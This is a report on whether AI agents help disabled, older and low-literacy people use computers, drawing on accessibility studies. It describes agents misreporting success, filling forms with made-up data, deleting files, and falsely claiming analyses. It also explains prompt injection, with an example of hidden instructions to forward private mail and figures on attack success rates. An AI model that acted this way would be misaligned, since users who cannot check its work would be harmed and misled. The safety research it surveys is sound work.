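The agent saves time only if $a < ph$. With $h$ = 211 seconds and $p$ = 0.783, the whole attempt would have to take less than 165 seconds, but Sonnet 4.5 took 325 seconds, not counting the time to check its work. Savant's average attempt took 101 seconds, well below its limit of about 323 seconds ($h$ = 395 seconds, $p$ = 18/22).

This is a crude test, since people can do something else while an agent works. It also doesn't apply to tasks that a person can't do alone, such as the screen recording task, which none of the eight blind and low-vision participants completed. For those tasks, even a slow agent with a moderate chance of success could be worth having. Sonnet 4.5 was expensive, though, at about $17 per run, or $3,060 for all 180 runs.

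### Shopping and browsing by voice

As well as saving time, agents may give blind people access to important information that websites put in pictures. *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 12 Korean adults who were blind or had severe low vision. Participants spent 50 minutes shopping on Naver, a large Korean website, using Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI introduced in 2025. They spoke their requests, and a researcher typed them in so that speech recognition errors would not affect the results.

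Participants asked the agent how a garment looked, which colours go together and what was in fashion. A screen reader can read out a product's text but can't judge how a garment looks. Participants also wanted precise descriptions such as "melange gray", and all 12 asked for popular products and for summaries of reviews.

Listening also limited how much people could take in. They could compare at most about three products at a time, and they wanted the name, price and rating first. Many found it hard to think of an open-ended request and preferred the agent to suggest choices, such as the available styles of jeans. People repeatedly asked the agent to confirm an item before adding it to the basket, and they worried that it might have misread or invented a detail.

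The study was designed to find out what people want from a shopping agent, and it gives no completion rate to compare with OLLA's. Participants made no payments, so their worries about letting an agent pay went untested. As Shin and colleagues acknowledge, all the participants had lost their sight after birth. People who have never seen colours may ask for different descriptions.

A smaller study shows how a commercial product can fall short. Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026), in *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, watched a computer engineer with very little sight use the voice mode of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. His tasks were to choose and configure a product on a shopping site and to fill in a form on a government website.

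He liked how naturally he could talk to Comet and how it adjusted the amount of detail in its answers. But Comet was silent while it worked. During one long delay, he knew it had not crashed only because he could make out a coloured animation around the edge of the page, which a blind user could not have seen. Comet also filled in the government form with made-up data without asking him, and picked a product option without telling him there was a choice.

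He was still optimistic about such browsers. The study shows that these problems were present in a product on sale in May 2026, but it can't show how common they are because it had only one participant, an engineer familiar with the technology.

### Delegation or guidance?

Participants in the OLLA study had three weeks to try an agent, and they did not always want it to take over. "I may not want it to do the whole task for me," one told Kodandaram and colleagues. Sometimes they wanted it to describe an unfamiliar window before they decided what to do, or to explain where they were when they got stuck. They also wanted it to ask before deleting files, changing settings or taking other actions that were hard to undo. They were happy to delegate some work, especially tedious formatting and file management.

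Participants in the A11y-CUA study by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues similarly said that an agent should add to their way of working, not replace it. They wanted it to suggest a next step or a shortcut, take over routine parts of a job when asked, describe what it was doing and make its actions easy to undo. Developers have begun to build such agents, including Morae, a research prototype that pauses when the user has a choice to make.

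An assistant that only gives guidance can already help a good deal. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes AskEase, an add-on for the NVDA screen reader that tells people which keys to press but doesn't press them. When the user asks a question, AskEase sends it to an AI model along with a screenshot, the screen reader's recent speech and relevant pages from the software's documentation. The model replies with short keyboard steps, which the user can go through one by one without leaving the document.

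Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, tested AskEase with 12 blind people who had little experience of the program they were assigned, either Word or Excel. Each person had 20 minutes for two unfamiliar tasks with AskEase and 20 minutes for two more with the tools they normally used to get help. They completed 18 of 24 tasks with AskEase and six of 24 with their usual tools. For most of them, the usual tool was a chatbot or a search engine, which tended to give long answers with instructions to click on things.

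The trial therefore shows that guidance designed for screen readers works better than guidance designed for sighted people. One participant, a programmer, also provided an unplanned comparison between guidance and delegation. When using his own tools, he gave both Excel tasks to a coding agent, which finished them in under eight minutes without him ever opening Excel. With AskEase, he completed only one task in 20 minutes.

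However, the coding agent turned his spreadsheet into an empty file, and he had to make another copy of the original before he could continue. Chen and colleagues present this as a reason people still need step-by-step guidance. That is a fair point, but he was also the only person in the trial to delegate the work, and he finished faster than anyone else. He was experienced enough to notice the damage and repair it, but many office workers, blind or sighted, would not be.

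Some reasons for preferring guidance would weaken if agents became more reliable. People who have seen an agent fail half the time will want to supervise it. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on agents that explain their actions, notes that web pages often change before the user can inspect the result. It recommends that agents tell users enough to follow their progress and decide whether to step in. Users might want fewer of these explanations from an agent that rarely made mistakes.

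Even if agents were perfect, blind and low-vision people would have other reasons to do some tasks themselves. One AskEase participant said that after being guided through an operation once, she would be able to do it herself the next time. Another said that blind people had often gone into traditional occupations such as massage, and that learning to format Word documents would help him keep up with his colleagues. An agent could format the documents for him, but he would not learn the skill. People also want to make some choices themselves, such as which jacket to buy.

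Guidance can't help when a program offers no way to do something by keyboard. For example, when the researchers tested AskEase with a request to draw a red circle, its instructions involved dragging the mouse. Guidance also works less well in programs with unlabelled buttons, because the model has to guess what they do. The case for delegation is strongest in such badly designed software, where an agent that can use a mouse may be able to do what the user can't. Most people will probably want both kinds of help, depending on the task.

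### What newer models change

Most of the models in these trials date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and Savant used the much older GPT-4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a later model, and Comet may also have used a model released after 2025.

Agents have improved since then, and the best now complete nearly all of the short tasks in Artificial Analysis's office test. Many of OLLA's failures were on similar tasks, like setting a font size or choosing the right type of chart, so an agent built on a current model would probably score higher than OLLA's 52.5%.

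Better models could also make delegation worthwhile for experienced screen-reader users. Suppose an agent succeeded on 98% of the A11y-CUA tasks and took 90 seconds on each, about what GPT-6 Astra achieved in the office test. By the earlier formula, a user who needs 211 seconds by hand would save time if the request and the check together took less than about 117 seconds. With Sonnet 4.5, delegation would not have saved time even if both were instant. The tasks in the two tests are different, so the 117-second estimate is only a guess at what current agents could offer.

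High scores on tests with carefully written tasks may not carry over to people's own requests. Sonnet 4.6 completed 48.5% of the commands in the OLLA study, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, completed 78.3% of the tasks in A11y-CUA. The A11y-CUA tasks came with a short explanation and precise instructions, whereas the OLLA commands were whatever people chose to say. Differences in the software around the models may also explain part of the gap.

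People also find it hard to describe a task in a program they don't know. One AskEase participant wanted a column of ID numbers padded to seven digits with leading zeros. She asked how to make her "rows" of numbers start with 0, and AskEase gave her instructions for putting a single zero before each one. A more capable model might ask what she meant, but it would have to detect that the request was unclear.

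Several of the other problems have little to do with how well a model can operate a computer. Comet's silence was a design fault, and a better model in the same browser would be just as silent. Some websites may also block agents, and a more skilful agent would not solve that. On AppleVis, an online community for blind and low-vision people, one user reported being unable to order groceries from Amazon through OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, and blamed Amazon's reluctance to let outside systems in. This is one person's account, and the explanation may be wrong.

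It is also unclear whether newer agents have become better at working by keyboard, which they would need to do to teach users or share control with them. The office test allowed the mouse, so its scores don't measure keyboard skill. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues have released their recordings of blind and low-vision people at work, which developers could use to train or test an agent for keyboard work.

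The commands from the OLLA study are also public, so researchers could rerun them with a current model to get a more up-to-date completion rate. They would need to repeat the three-week study with blind users to learn whether people would now trust an agent with their banking, or try again in OneNote after a failure in Word.

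## Can agents help people with other disabilities or few computer skills?

They probably can, but the evidence comes from people trying an agent far less often than it does for blind people. For people with motor impairments, the evidence is mostly counts of the spoken commands that an agent could save. Researchers have tested agents on requests made by older people, and the best model completed half of them. For people with cognitive disabilities or low literacy, the evidence is mainly prototypes, simulations and personal accounts. Using an agent also takes some skill, money and equipment, which not everyone in these groups has.

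### Motor impairments

Many people who can't use a mouse or keyboard control their computer by voice and have to speak a command for every click. Agents have long looked like a remedy. In an article about *MIND2WEB*, ZME Science described a hypothetical user with limited motor control booking a flight with one typed sentence instead of 14 separate actions. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) predict that web agents could widen access for disabled people and those with few digital skills, but they tested their agents on browsing benchmarks.

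Trials of agents with motor-impaired users are hard to find, so a worked example has to stand in for them. Colin Hughes, a former BBC producer who campaigns for accessible technology, suggests one in Aestumanda's *Beyond the chatbox*. The user wants to reply to John's email, thank him for a document and say that they will review it tomorrow. With step-by-step voice control, and assuming that John's message is at the top of the inbox, the commands are roughly:

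1. Open the email program.
2. Click "Reply".
3. Move to the body of the message.
4. Dictate the text.
5. Find the "Send" button.
6. Confirm.

With an agent, the user would make one request and give one approval, which saves four commands.

Hughes also lists correcting an error, which can take almost as many commands as the rest of the job. In *VoiceAlign*, Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah (2026) asked 16 people to use Apple's Voice Control to correct sentences that each contained one mistake. Participants needed an average of 4.92 commands per correction, and 26.9% of their commands failed. A third of the failures were timeouts, which happen when the speaker pauses for more than a second or two and the system discards the command. Slightly more came from wording the system did not accept, such as "remove" instead of "delete".

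Adding that average to the email example gives these totals:

| | Step by step | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 6 | 2 |
| One wrong word, corrected with voice control | about 11 | about 7 |
| One wrong word, corrected by asking the agent | – | 4 |
| The agent fails and the user starts again | – | 8 |

If both methods produce the same number of wrong words, using the agent still takes four fewer commands. But if the agent gets a word wrong that the user would have dictated correctly, fixing it with voice control takes more commands than the agent saved. Asking the agent to fix it takes fewer (one request and one new approval), but doing this twice brings the total back to six.

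Complete failures also reduce the saving. At the 52.5% success rate that Kodandaram and colleagues recorded among blind users, the average would be $2 + 0.475 \times 6 \approx 4.9$ commands, a saving of about one. At a 95% success rate, the average would be 2.3 commands. Both figures assume that a failed attempt leaves nothing to undo, such as a half-written reply to the wrong person.

The correction figure is probably too high for a short email. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah surrounded each faulty sentence with correct copies, so participants often needed an extra command to pick out the right word. The participants had no speech difficulties, and the researchers did not recruit them as disabled people. Someone who uses voice control every day would know the commands better. But people who can use their hands can correct errors more easily by typing. In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text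 Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (2016), people who dictated phone messages spent 86% of their correction time on the keyboard.

Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah built a program, VoiceAlign, that reduces these errors without a full agent. It waits longer for the speaker to finish and uses a language model to turn ordinary phrasing into a command that Voice Control accepts. A second group of 12 people needed 3.67 commands per correction with it, and 13.7% of their commands failed. The user still directs every step, so there is less to check afterwards. The researchers also trained a small model for this task. It runs on a laptop and responds within a fifth of a second.

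### When speech recognition fails

Speech recognition errors caused most of VoiceAlign's remaining failures. Such errors are a much bigger problem for some disabled people. *AdaptType* (2026), a study of text entry in virtual reality for people with upper-body motor impairments, notes that voice input may not work for people with dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles.

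In *Design Recommendations Based on Speech Analysis for Disability-Friendly Interfaces* (2023), disabled participants spoke 146 commands to a home automation system, which misrecognised 24% of them. The system recognised every command from one person but misrecognised 53% of another's. A third person gave up after it recognised none of their four attempts. Speech recognition may have improved since, but an agent that relied on the same system for spoken instructions would have been no use to the third person, however well it could operate a computer.

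Some people type with their eyes, looking at one letter after another. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) describes one such user, who learned a system that expands abbreviations into full sentences. After about ten practice dialogues, the user's speed rose from under five words a minute to over ten. About 15% of the words were wrong, compared with none under the user's normal method, but only two of the errors seriously affected the meaning.

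Hughes's request is 16 words long, while the reply itself could be nine: "Thank you for the document. I'll review it tomorrow." At five words a minute, the request takes 84 seconds longer to type, which might cancel out the time saved on clicking. The user could write something shorter, such as "thank John, will review tomorrow", if the agent could be trusted to fill in the rest. Agents should help eye typists most with jobs like the flight booking, where one sentence replaces a lot of clicking.

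### Cognitive and learning disabilities

Websites can be hard to use for people who have trouble remembering a sequence of steps or reading a crowded page. An agent could carry out the steps and describe the result in simple words. The closest research is on other kinds of software. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), for example, is a case study of how people with Down syndrome use a voice assistant, and it draws on earlier work about designing simpler web pages.

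*LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025), an analysis of social media posts, includes one by a person who sometimes uses ChatGPT "to help organize my thoughts because I have a learning disability". This person finds a chatbot useful for writing, but we can't tell much from the post about whether they could hand over a benefits application to an agent and tell if it had been filled in correctly.

The same post cites Canadian law, and in Canada "learning disability" usually refers to conditions such as dyslexia, but the AI model that sorted the posts labelled it an intellectual disability. This confusion is a problem for anyone planning a trial, because the two groups may need quite different things from an agent. Someone with dyslexia might want a confirmation read aloud and then spot a wrong date immediately, while someone with an intellectual disability might need help deciding whether the result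 is what they wanted.

### Older people

Older people often struggle with unfamiliar apps, and an agent would let them describe what they want instead of learning each app's menus. For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people in China aged 59 to 84 about what they would like an agent to do on their phones, and collected 249 usable requests involving 20 apps.

The requests look very different from those in most benchmarks. More than three quarters were under 20 characters, and 38% left out information the agent needed. Another 19% described a problem without naming an action, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." A person would understand this as a request to turn up the volume, but an agent may treat it as a question about why phones are quiet.

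Zhan and colleagues ran nine models and agents on the requests. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 49.8% overall. It completed 70% of the 130 tasks in live apps, but only 28% of the other 119, where the agent's actions had to match routes people had recorded in advance. Those 119 tasks included payments and travel, so they may have been harder, but the scoring could also have failed an agent for taking a valid route that nobody had recorded.

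The researchers then rewrote 100 of the requests as short, clear instructions and ran them again. The agent AutoGLM completed 61 instead of 37, and Qwen3-VL-Flash, a small model, completed 46 instead of 23. So how people phrase a request makes a large difference. It is less certain that age is the reason. AutoGLM also did better on the 18 requests that the researchers had already classed as clear, completing nine after the rewrite instead of five. Zhan and colleagues compared the requests with benchmark instructions, not with requests from younger people, who might be just as vague when talking to a phone.

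Problems with wording may be easier to fix than poor operating skill. Of AutoGLM's 63 failures in live apps, 57% came from misunderstanding the request or attempting something it could not do, and only 3% from tapping the wrong place or sending a faulty action. Users could send only one message in the test, so an agent could not ask "Which number do you want to block?" The researchers did not test OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, which might guess people's meaning more often.

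Older people may well be able to answer such questions. In *Helping the Helper* (2026), 34 people aged 63 to 91 rated follow-up questions and technical advice written by an AI model. They mostly felt able to answer the questions, and in 81.6% of their responses they said they could follow the advice. But they only rated the advice, and people often overestimate how well they can follow instructions. At least ten of the 34 had a master's degree or doctorate, so the group was not typical of people their age.

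Neither study had older people use an agent and judge what it had done. Zhan and colleagues collected the requests from older people and then ran the agents themselves.

### Low literacy and few digital skills

This group is large even in rich countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, tested adults aged 16 to 65 in 2023. *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that an average of 26% scored at the two lowest levels in literacy and 29% in adaptive problem solving, which involves defining a problem, finding information and working out a solution. Another OECD report, *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive*, found that 18% lacked basic proficiency in all three subjects, the third being numeracy. People aged 55 to 65 did worse than younger adults, and the survey left out everyone older. It did not directly measure whether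 people could use a computer, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how many might benefit from an agent.

*Measuring digital development* (2025), a report by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates that 2.2 billion people worldwide are offline. According to the trade publication Developing Telecoms, the same report shows that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. The ITU also finds that internet users are more likely to have communication skills than the skills needed to create content or stay safe online.

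An agent that people can phone avoids the need for both reading and internet access. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a system that enrols low-income mothers in a health programme in rural India, where health workers currently fill in the forms. More than half of the women in India's poorest fifth cannot read. The system asks one question at a time in Hindi, and the caller doesn't have to read, type or install anything. It fills in a form directly instead of operating a screen, but it removes the same barrier that a computer-use agent would have to remove.

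Dalmia and colleagues are piloting the system with a charity, but their published results come from 960 simulated calls assembled from recordings of five women reading scripted answers. The speech recogniser and extraction model they chose got 92.5% of the fields right. If errors were independent, a form with ten fields would be completely correct less than half the time. The scripts also left out the hesitations and changed answers of real callers. The researchers warn that wrong data could delay or deny care, and recommend a way to confirm or correct it.

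### What delegation requires

For people with few computer skills, handing a task to an agent is often easier than doing it, but they still have to describe the goal and recognise when the result is wrong. Those abilities overlap with the adaptive problem solving that the OECD tested, so some of the people who most need an agent may find it hardest to direct one.

Research on delegation tends to leave these people out. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied 20 people using OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails, write files and run commands. The study screened volunteers for the technical knowledge needed to use it, and everyone selected had already used ChatGPT. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites an experiment in which 248 people delegated everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The results depended on the quality of the agent's plan and how involved the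 user stayed. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), apparently describing the same experiment, singles out plans that seem plausible only on the surface. A beginner would have trouble telling such a plan from a good one.

Software can do some of the checking. FormBharo rejects a phone number that doesn't have ten digits, or a future date of birth for a child, and asks again. But it can't check whether a ten-digit number belongs to the caller. It would have to read the number back, and the caller would have to hear any mistake.

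Language is another barrier. When Dalmia and colleagues replaced perfect transcripts with the output of Hindi speech recognisers, one model's accuracy fell by about 41 percentage points, although most models lost far less. In *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a speech recogniser paired with a small language model handled 76% of single actions in Hindi, but only 3% of sequences in which one action depended on another. Long sequences are difficult in any language, so Hindi may not have caused the drop, but a Hindi speaker still could not have delegated much to that system.

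Price is a smaller obstacle than it was. Perplexity's Comet browser was at first available mainly to subscribers paying $200 a month, but it became free less than three months later, in October 2025. But people who depend on an agent may need to use it heavily. At $0.17 for a short task, the lowest price in the office test described earlier, 20 tasks a day would cost about $100 a month if the user paid the full cost.

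### Who uses agents so far

Early use of agents followed existing inequalities. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed Comet's desktop users from July to October 2025. Across the 100 countries with the most users of the agent, the number of users per million people had a strong positive correlation with national income per head (0.85 on logarithmic scales) and with average years of schooling (0.75). People in digital technology jobs made up 28% of the agent's users.

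The schooling figure compares countries, and rich countries have more of both schooling and computers, so it does not prove that better-educated people within a country use agents more. The study also covers a single American product, Comet, and five of its six authors work for Perplexity. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that studies of Claude and ChatGPT also found more use in richer countries, but that there is little evidence about Chinese platforms.

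The gap may be narrowing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania are catching up in ChatGPT use per person. People over 35 account for a growing share of messages in almost every country, and in France and Czechia their share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. These figures cover all uses of ChatGPT, most of which don't involve an agent operating a computer. The over-35 group also includes both 40-year-old accountants and 80-year-olds with their first smartphone, so its growth may not reflect more use by people with few computer skills.

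Figures by country, occupation and broad age group can't show whether disabled people use agents as much as everyone else. Researchers could find out by asking people in a survey about disability and whether they use assistive technology, and by separating those who tried an agent once from those who kept using it.

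## What are the risks of relying on an agent for access?

People who depend on an agent to use a computer face two risks. If they can't see or follow the screen, they may not find out that the agent has bought the wrong thing or submitted an incorrect form. The evidence for this risk is strong. Companies may also treat widespread reliance on agents as a reason to leave their websites and software inaccessible. This risk is harder to measure, but companies have already used an earlier kind of automated tool in this way.

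### Checking work you can't see

A sighted person who asks an agent to order a kettle can check the basket before paying. A blind person can do the same with a screen reader if the shop has labelled its page properly, but then they would have had less need for an agent. If the page has unlabelled buttons or puts prices inside images, they may have only the agent's report to rely on.

Some mistakes are hard to hear even in accessible software. Kodandaram and colleagues found that agents sometimes wrote an incomplete or wrong formula when a blind user asked for the average of cells B2 to B10. The result may still be a plausible number, so the user would have to open the cell and listen to the formula to find the error.

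Blind people already have ways of checking AI tools that describe images and documents, but *More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study, found that they generally couldn't verify the descriptions independently. Checking was easiest when they knew the subject, which is how one participant caught a wrong measurement. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) scans the barcode on a tin to check the AI's description. Another calls a human volunteer instead if the AI behaves oddly with money or a document. For medication labels and medical reports, participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) wanted confirmation from a sighted person or from several AI tools.

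A user can check an online purchase against a record that the agent did not write, such as the shop's confirmation email, but that email arrives after the payment. Asking the same agent to look again is a weaker check, because models often repeat their own misreadings. *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of web automation, suggests that software should compare an agent's claims with changes in the page's code, screenshots and logs. Some of its participants lost trust in an agent that misreported what it had done.

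### When an agent reports success

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often an agent is wrong when it reports finishing a task. For a week, four blind and low-vision people used TaxyAI, an open-source browser agent, for everyday web tasks. They made 576 requests that the agent could in principle carry out. It reported finishing 484 of them, of which 189 (39%) were correct.

In 113 of the other cases, the agent simply failed, for instance by adding an item to the basket as the cheapest without having sorted the results by price. In 107, the user had left out a detail, such as the travel dates, and the agent left the field empty or kept the default. In the remaining 75, several options fitted the request, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others.

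The 39% figure is a little too low. If someone asks for the cheapest sparkling water and three flavours cost the same, any of them satisfies the request. Counting the 75 cases like this as correct would raise the figure to 55%. But after interviewing the participants, Peng and colleagues reported that in 95% of the cases where the agent had not asked about a choice, the user never realised there was one.

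The participants still completed more of a sample of tasks with this agent than with a screen reader alone (40% compared with 25%), and each task took 42 seconds instead of 217. An unreliable agent may therefore be worth using for tasks where mistakes do little harm, but not for buying a plane ticket.

### Pausing for the user's choices

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make. At each step, it works roughly like this:

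1. Morae first takes any actions needed to reveal the options, such as sorting products by price.
2. The AI model writes questions about the request, the page and the actions so far, and answers them. One might be whether several products fit the request.
3. If the answers reveal no open choice, Morae carries on.
4. If they do, Morae checks whether it has enough detail for the user to decide. If not, it gathers more. If so, it stops and presents the options as buttons or text fields that work with a screen reader.

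The researchers tested Morae's pauses on 256 tasks, half of which needed one. Morae stopped at the right step in 65.6% of the tasks that needed a pause, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator. But it completed only 44.8% of the tasks that needed no pause, while Operator completed 55.5%. About 40% of Morae's pauses were premature or unnecessary.

Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI on a shopping site, a calendar and a document editor.

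| Average per participant | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (out of nine) | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched their preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Time per task | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Awareness of results (out of 7) | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

Morae took about 50% longer than Operator on each task, but participants completed more tasks with it. If the times are averages over all nine tasks, participants spent about 212 seconds per completed task with Morae and 200 with Operator. The pauses therefore added little time per completed task, even before counting the time it would take to return an unwanted purchase.

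Operator scored lower on awareness partly because it ran in a remote browser and showed the user pictures of it. Participants could not use their own screen readers to check whether a change to the page had gone through.

The trial probably favoured Morae, because the tasks came from the same set of 256, half of which needed a pause. Morae's advantage might shrink on simpler tasks. All ten participants preferred it, although one was comfortable with fewer interruptions and suggested letting users choose how many they get.

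### Requests that need a second look

Asking about preferences is not enough if the request itself is flawed. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested how agents handle such requests with a benchmark called BLIND-ACT. ("Blind" describes agents that press on regardless of context, not their users.)

In 30 of its 90 tasks, the problem lies in the material the agent has to handle. For example, a user asks the agent to share agenda notes with colleagues, and the agent sends the whole document, including private notes. Another 30 requests are ambiguous. When asked to run a script that tidies a folder, agents often guessed from the names of two scripts and ran one that deleted all the files. The other 30 are contradictory or impossible, such as a request to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

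On average, the nine models showed an intention to take the undesired action in 80.8% of the tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of intention, at 63.3%, while GPT-5's was 85.5%. Instructing the models to consider the context or to reflect before acting reduced the problem but did not remove it.

These percentages don't measure how often agents go wrong in everyday use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour. The models they tested are also old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports significantly less reckless behaviour than in earlier models, though based on different tests.

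In one example, an agent filling in a tax form assumed that the user was a citizen and had a disability, because this lowered the tax. A user who couldn't read the form might submit a false declaration without knowing it.

### Prompt injection and private data

A prompt injection is text hidden in a page or message that tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions. For example, an email that the user wants summarised might contain hidden instructions to forward recent private messages to a stranger. A sighted user might notice the agent starting a new email, but a blind user would know only if the agent announced it.

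These attacks have become much less successful. In Anthropic's browser tests, they worked in about 4% of attempts on Opus 5 without extra safeguards, compared with about 30% on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack worked in any of the 129 test scenarios. On a separate benchmark, an attacker with 15 tries had a 2% chance of success against Opus 5 and 20% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

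No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is a very good result, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2% if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks. Attackers will also keep trying new methods. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the result with OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

More capable models are not always safer. Attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5 also worked about 30% of the time when it ran without safeguards. Users therefore need to know which safeguards a product uses, as well as which model it runs.

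Agents can expose private data even when no one attacks them. According to a court description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction* (2026), Perplexity's shopping assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to the company's servers. On a shopping site, these might show a home address or past orders. A blind person may not know what else is on the screen when the agent takes a screenshot.

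### What confirmation prompts cost

An agent can reduce several of these risks by asking for confirmation before it acts, which blind participants told Kodandaram and colleagues they wanted. If it reads out the product, price and delivery address before paying, the user has a chance to catch a mistake. The user might also be able to refuse an injected instruction to send money.

However, each prompt gives the user more work to do. By the earlier estimate, delegating to a fast current agent would save a screen-reader user time only if the request and the check took less than about 117 seconds in total. If the request takes 20 seconds and each prompt takes 15 seconds to hear and answer, the seventh prompt uses up the saving.

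Someone who controls a computer by voice would reach the limit sooner. In the earlier email example, the agent saved four spoken commands, so four more approvals would cancel the benefit. People who face constant prompts may also start approving them without listening.

It therefore makes sense for an agent to ask the user before making payments, deleting anything or messaging other people, but not before every click. Peng and colleagues suggest scoring each step by how much it needs a pause, so that an agent would stop more readily at a payment window than while scrolling. They would adjust the threshold for pausing to each user.

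Confirmation prompts don't protect users if the information in them is wrong. An agent that has misread $240 as $24 will ask the user to approve $24. Software could take the price directly from the page's code, or let the user inspect the page with their own screen reader before the final click.

One Morae participant wanted the agent to give a confidence score for its suggestions. The score would be useful only if it matched the agent's accuracy. In its review of Opus 5's training, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases, mostly in mathematics, where the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In one, it guessed the solution to a visual puzzle and then described an analysis it had not done. Anthropic also found that the model disclosed its own poor work substantially more often, so misplaced confidence may become less of a problem.

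### Overlays as a precedent

Accessibility itself could suffer if companies point to agents instead of repairing their products. The closest precedent is the website overlay, which is code that a site's owner can add without repairing the underlying pages. It is meant to correct accessibility faults automatically as each page loads, and it often gives visitors a menu of display settings.

The company accessiBe claimed that its AI-powered overlay could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's main accessibility standard. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the claim was false and that the product failed on basic parts of websites such as menus, headings and tables. It also accused accessiBe of hiding its connections to supposedly independent reviewers. In 2025 accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million, and the Commission barred it from making such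 compliance claims without evidence.

Some disabled people had complained long before this that overlays duplicated features they already had and interfered with their screen readers. In 2021 the National Federation of the Blind, an American membership organisation, revoked accessiBe's sponsorship of its convention and called the company's behaviour harmful to the advancement of blind people.

The user usually chooses an agent and can turn it off, whereas a site's owner imposes an overlay on every visitor. An agent can also do more than an overlay, such as pressing an unlabelled button that it recognises from a picture. But this gives owners a more plausible excuse for leaving their sites inaccessible. A shop could tell blind customers to use an agent, and for many purchases that would work.

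The customers would then bear the cost. Suppose a shop leaves its checkout button unlabelled, and 500 blind customers each need an agent for one order a week. At $0.17 an order, the lowest price in the office test, they would together pay about $4,400 a year, and they would also have to check the agent's work. The shop could avoid this by labelling the button once. Peng and colleagues present Morae as a way round inaccessible pages, but they still strongly encourage developers to make their interfaces accessible and easy to use.

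### Do agents reward accessible design?

Agents could also have the opposite effect, by giving companies a commercial reason to label their pages. The test site in *WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024), a set of diagnostic tests for web agents, had a button with an icon but no label in the code. The agent natbot, which reads a page's code and not its appearance, couldn't use the button. After Li and Waldo added an accessibility label, natbot clicked it in all eight trials of that task. A shop that wanted orders from agents like natbot would have to label its buttons too, which would help its blind customers.

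However, natbot dates from 2022, and the best agents in the office test worked from screenshots alone. An agent that can recognise a magnifying glass icon doesn't need the word "search" in the code. Labels still help some browser agents, but a company can no longer assume that agents will fail without them.

Labels are only part of accessibility. Many disabled people also need keyboard access to every control and a visible sign of which one is selected. An agent that uses a mouse needs neither, so a company could make its site work well for agents without providing them.

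Companies might build separate pages for agents. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that websites publish content for agents alongside content for people, and gradually move to publishing for agents first. This might make agents more reliable, because they would not have to interpret pages designed for people to look at. But it would also remove much of the incentive to improve the pages that screen-reader users visit.

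### Agents as accessibility testers

Companies could also use agents to find accessibility faults. Automated checkers can detect some faults in a page's code, such as a missing label, but someone usually has to try a menu to find out whether it works from the keyboard. An agent can do this test too.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?*, tested whether agents could detect 121 faults that human reviewers had confirmed in four web applications. Some prompts named the faulty element and the rule to check, while others named only the rule or a broad category such as keyboard use. The researchers also repaired each fault and tested whether agents would still report it.

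The agents found some faults when told where to look and what to check, but did worse when they had to find the faulty element themselves. They could not reliably list every fault without also reporting false ones. Giving them the text of the standards did not consistently help, which suggests that a lack of information about the rules was only part of the problem. They also had trouble gathering evidence from the page and matching it to the right element.

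A developer might therefore use an agent to investigate a suspected fault. But an agent's failure to find faults is weak evidence that a site is accessible, and a company that advertised compliance on this basis would be repeating accessiBe's claim.

### Websites that block agents

People who depend on agents can also lose access when a website blocks the agents. Many sites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, and some block AI crawlers by default. Crawlers collect pages in bulk, while an agent might place one person's order, but a crude block may stop both.

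The best-known legal dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 a US district court barred Comet's assistant from Amazon's site. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent*, explain that Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law, which both cover unauthorised access to computers.

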